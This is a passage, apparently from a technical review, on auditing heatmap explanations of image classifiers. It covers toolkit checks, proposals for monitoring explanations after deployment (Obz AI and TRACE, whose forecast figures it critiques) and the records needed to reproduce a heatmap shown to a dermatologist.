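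Before scoring real heatmaps, an auditor can quickly test any toolkit by entering the four-patch formula as the model, turning off rescaling, and checking that heatmap 1 gets a deletion area of 0.45 and an insertion area of 0.70. A different result would mean that the toolkit has a bug or uses a different definition.

### Proposals for continuous checking

An audit before release can't detect a fault introduced by a later update. Two proposals would keep checking explanations while a system is in use, but there are no published results for either from a deployed image system.

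*Explain and Monitor Deep Learning Models for Computer Vision using Obz AI* (Chung and Binda, 2025) proposes software that logs each input image with its prediction, heatmap and measured features, and a flag if the image looks unusual. The software can score a heatmap's compactness and use perturbation curves to score its fidelity. The demonstrations use research models on public photographs and on CT scans of 854 lung nodules, and include no fidelity scores.

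The unusual-image flag could warn a hospital that a new scanner produces different images, but it doesn't test the heatmap. The paper's list of logged items doesn't include the model version or the explainer's settings, although it ends with "and others". Users can also delete logs from the dashboard, so an auditor would need a protected copy.

Pathak (2026), in *TRACE*, proposes a score for the share of decisions that a system can't explain well enough. Each week, the operator samples 500 decisions and calculates the quality of each explanation:

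quality = 0.5 · confidence + 0.3 · agreement + 0.2 · stability

Confidence is the share of variation in the prediction explained by the top eight features. Agreement measures how closely SHAP and LIME explanations match, and stability measures how consistent explanations of similar decisions are from week to week. The score is the share of decisions whose quality falls below a chosen threshold. A separate daily check covers high-risk decisions.

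The only test is a year-long case study of a bank-fraud model that uses tabular transaction data. The share of poorly explained decisions rose from 0.11 to 0.23 while accuracy stayed stable, which supports monitoring explanations separately. The forecasting result is much weaker. The paper says the system breached its limit of 0.25 in week 52, as predicted in week 26, but the reported value for week 52 was 0.23. The forecast is also inconsistent with the paper's other figures, because a score of 0.17 in week 26 that rose by the stated 0.008 a week would have reached the limit in week 36, not week 50.

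TRACE would also need different measurements for images. None of its three components tests whether changing the input changes the score, so two explainers that share a mistake could do well. Rerunning the heatmaps and deletion tests on a fixed set of images after every update would be a more direct check, because any change in the results would come from the software. A fresh weekly sample could show whether new kinds of images cause problems.

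### Records for reproducing one displayed heatmap

If a patient complains six months after a diagnosis, an auditor may want to recreate the heatmap that the dermatologist saw. Sarpong and Commey's checklist covers the method and display in general, but recreating a particular heatmap also requires the exact files and values used that day.

| Stage | What the system should record |
|---|---|
| Input | The original photograph; the crop, resizing and colour order; the exact array that the model received |
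| Model | A digital fingerprint (hash) of the model file; its compression and numerical precision; the device and the software that ran it |
| Output | The raw value for every class; the decision threshold; the label on the screen |
| Explainer | Library and version; the class and type of score explained; layer, baseline, number of steps or masks, and random seed |
| Raw heatmap | The unrounded values before enlargement or colouring |
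| Display | Treatment of negative values; enlargement method; minimum and maximum of the colour scale; threshold, colours and position on the photograph |
| Screen | A copy of the final picture with its caption, and the time |

*Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* shows the detail needed to specify an explainer. For SmoothGrad, it lists the library and version (Zennit 0.5.1), the noise level (0.1) and the number of noisy copies (20). Reproducing those heatmaps exactly would also require the random seed.

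A vendor that can't keep patient photographs can store a hash of each one, which the auditor can use to confirm that the clinic's copy is the same file. The auditor then reruns the process and compares the results stage by stage. If the class values match but the raw heatmaps don't, the fault is in the explainer or its settings. If the raw heatmaps match but the displayed images differ, the fault is in the display code.
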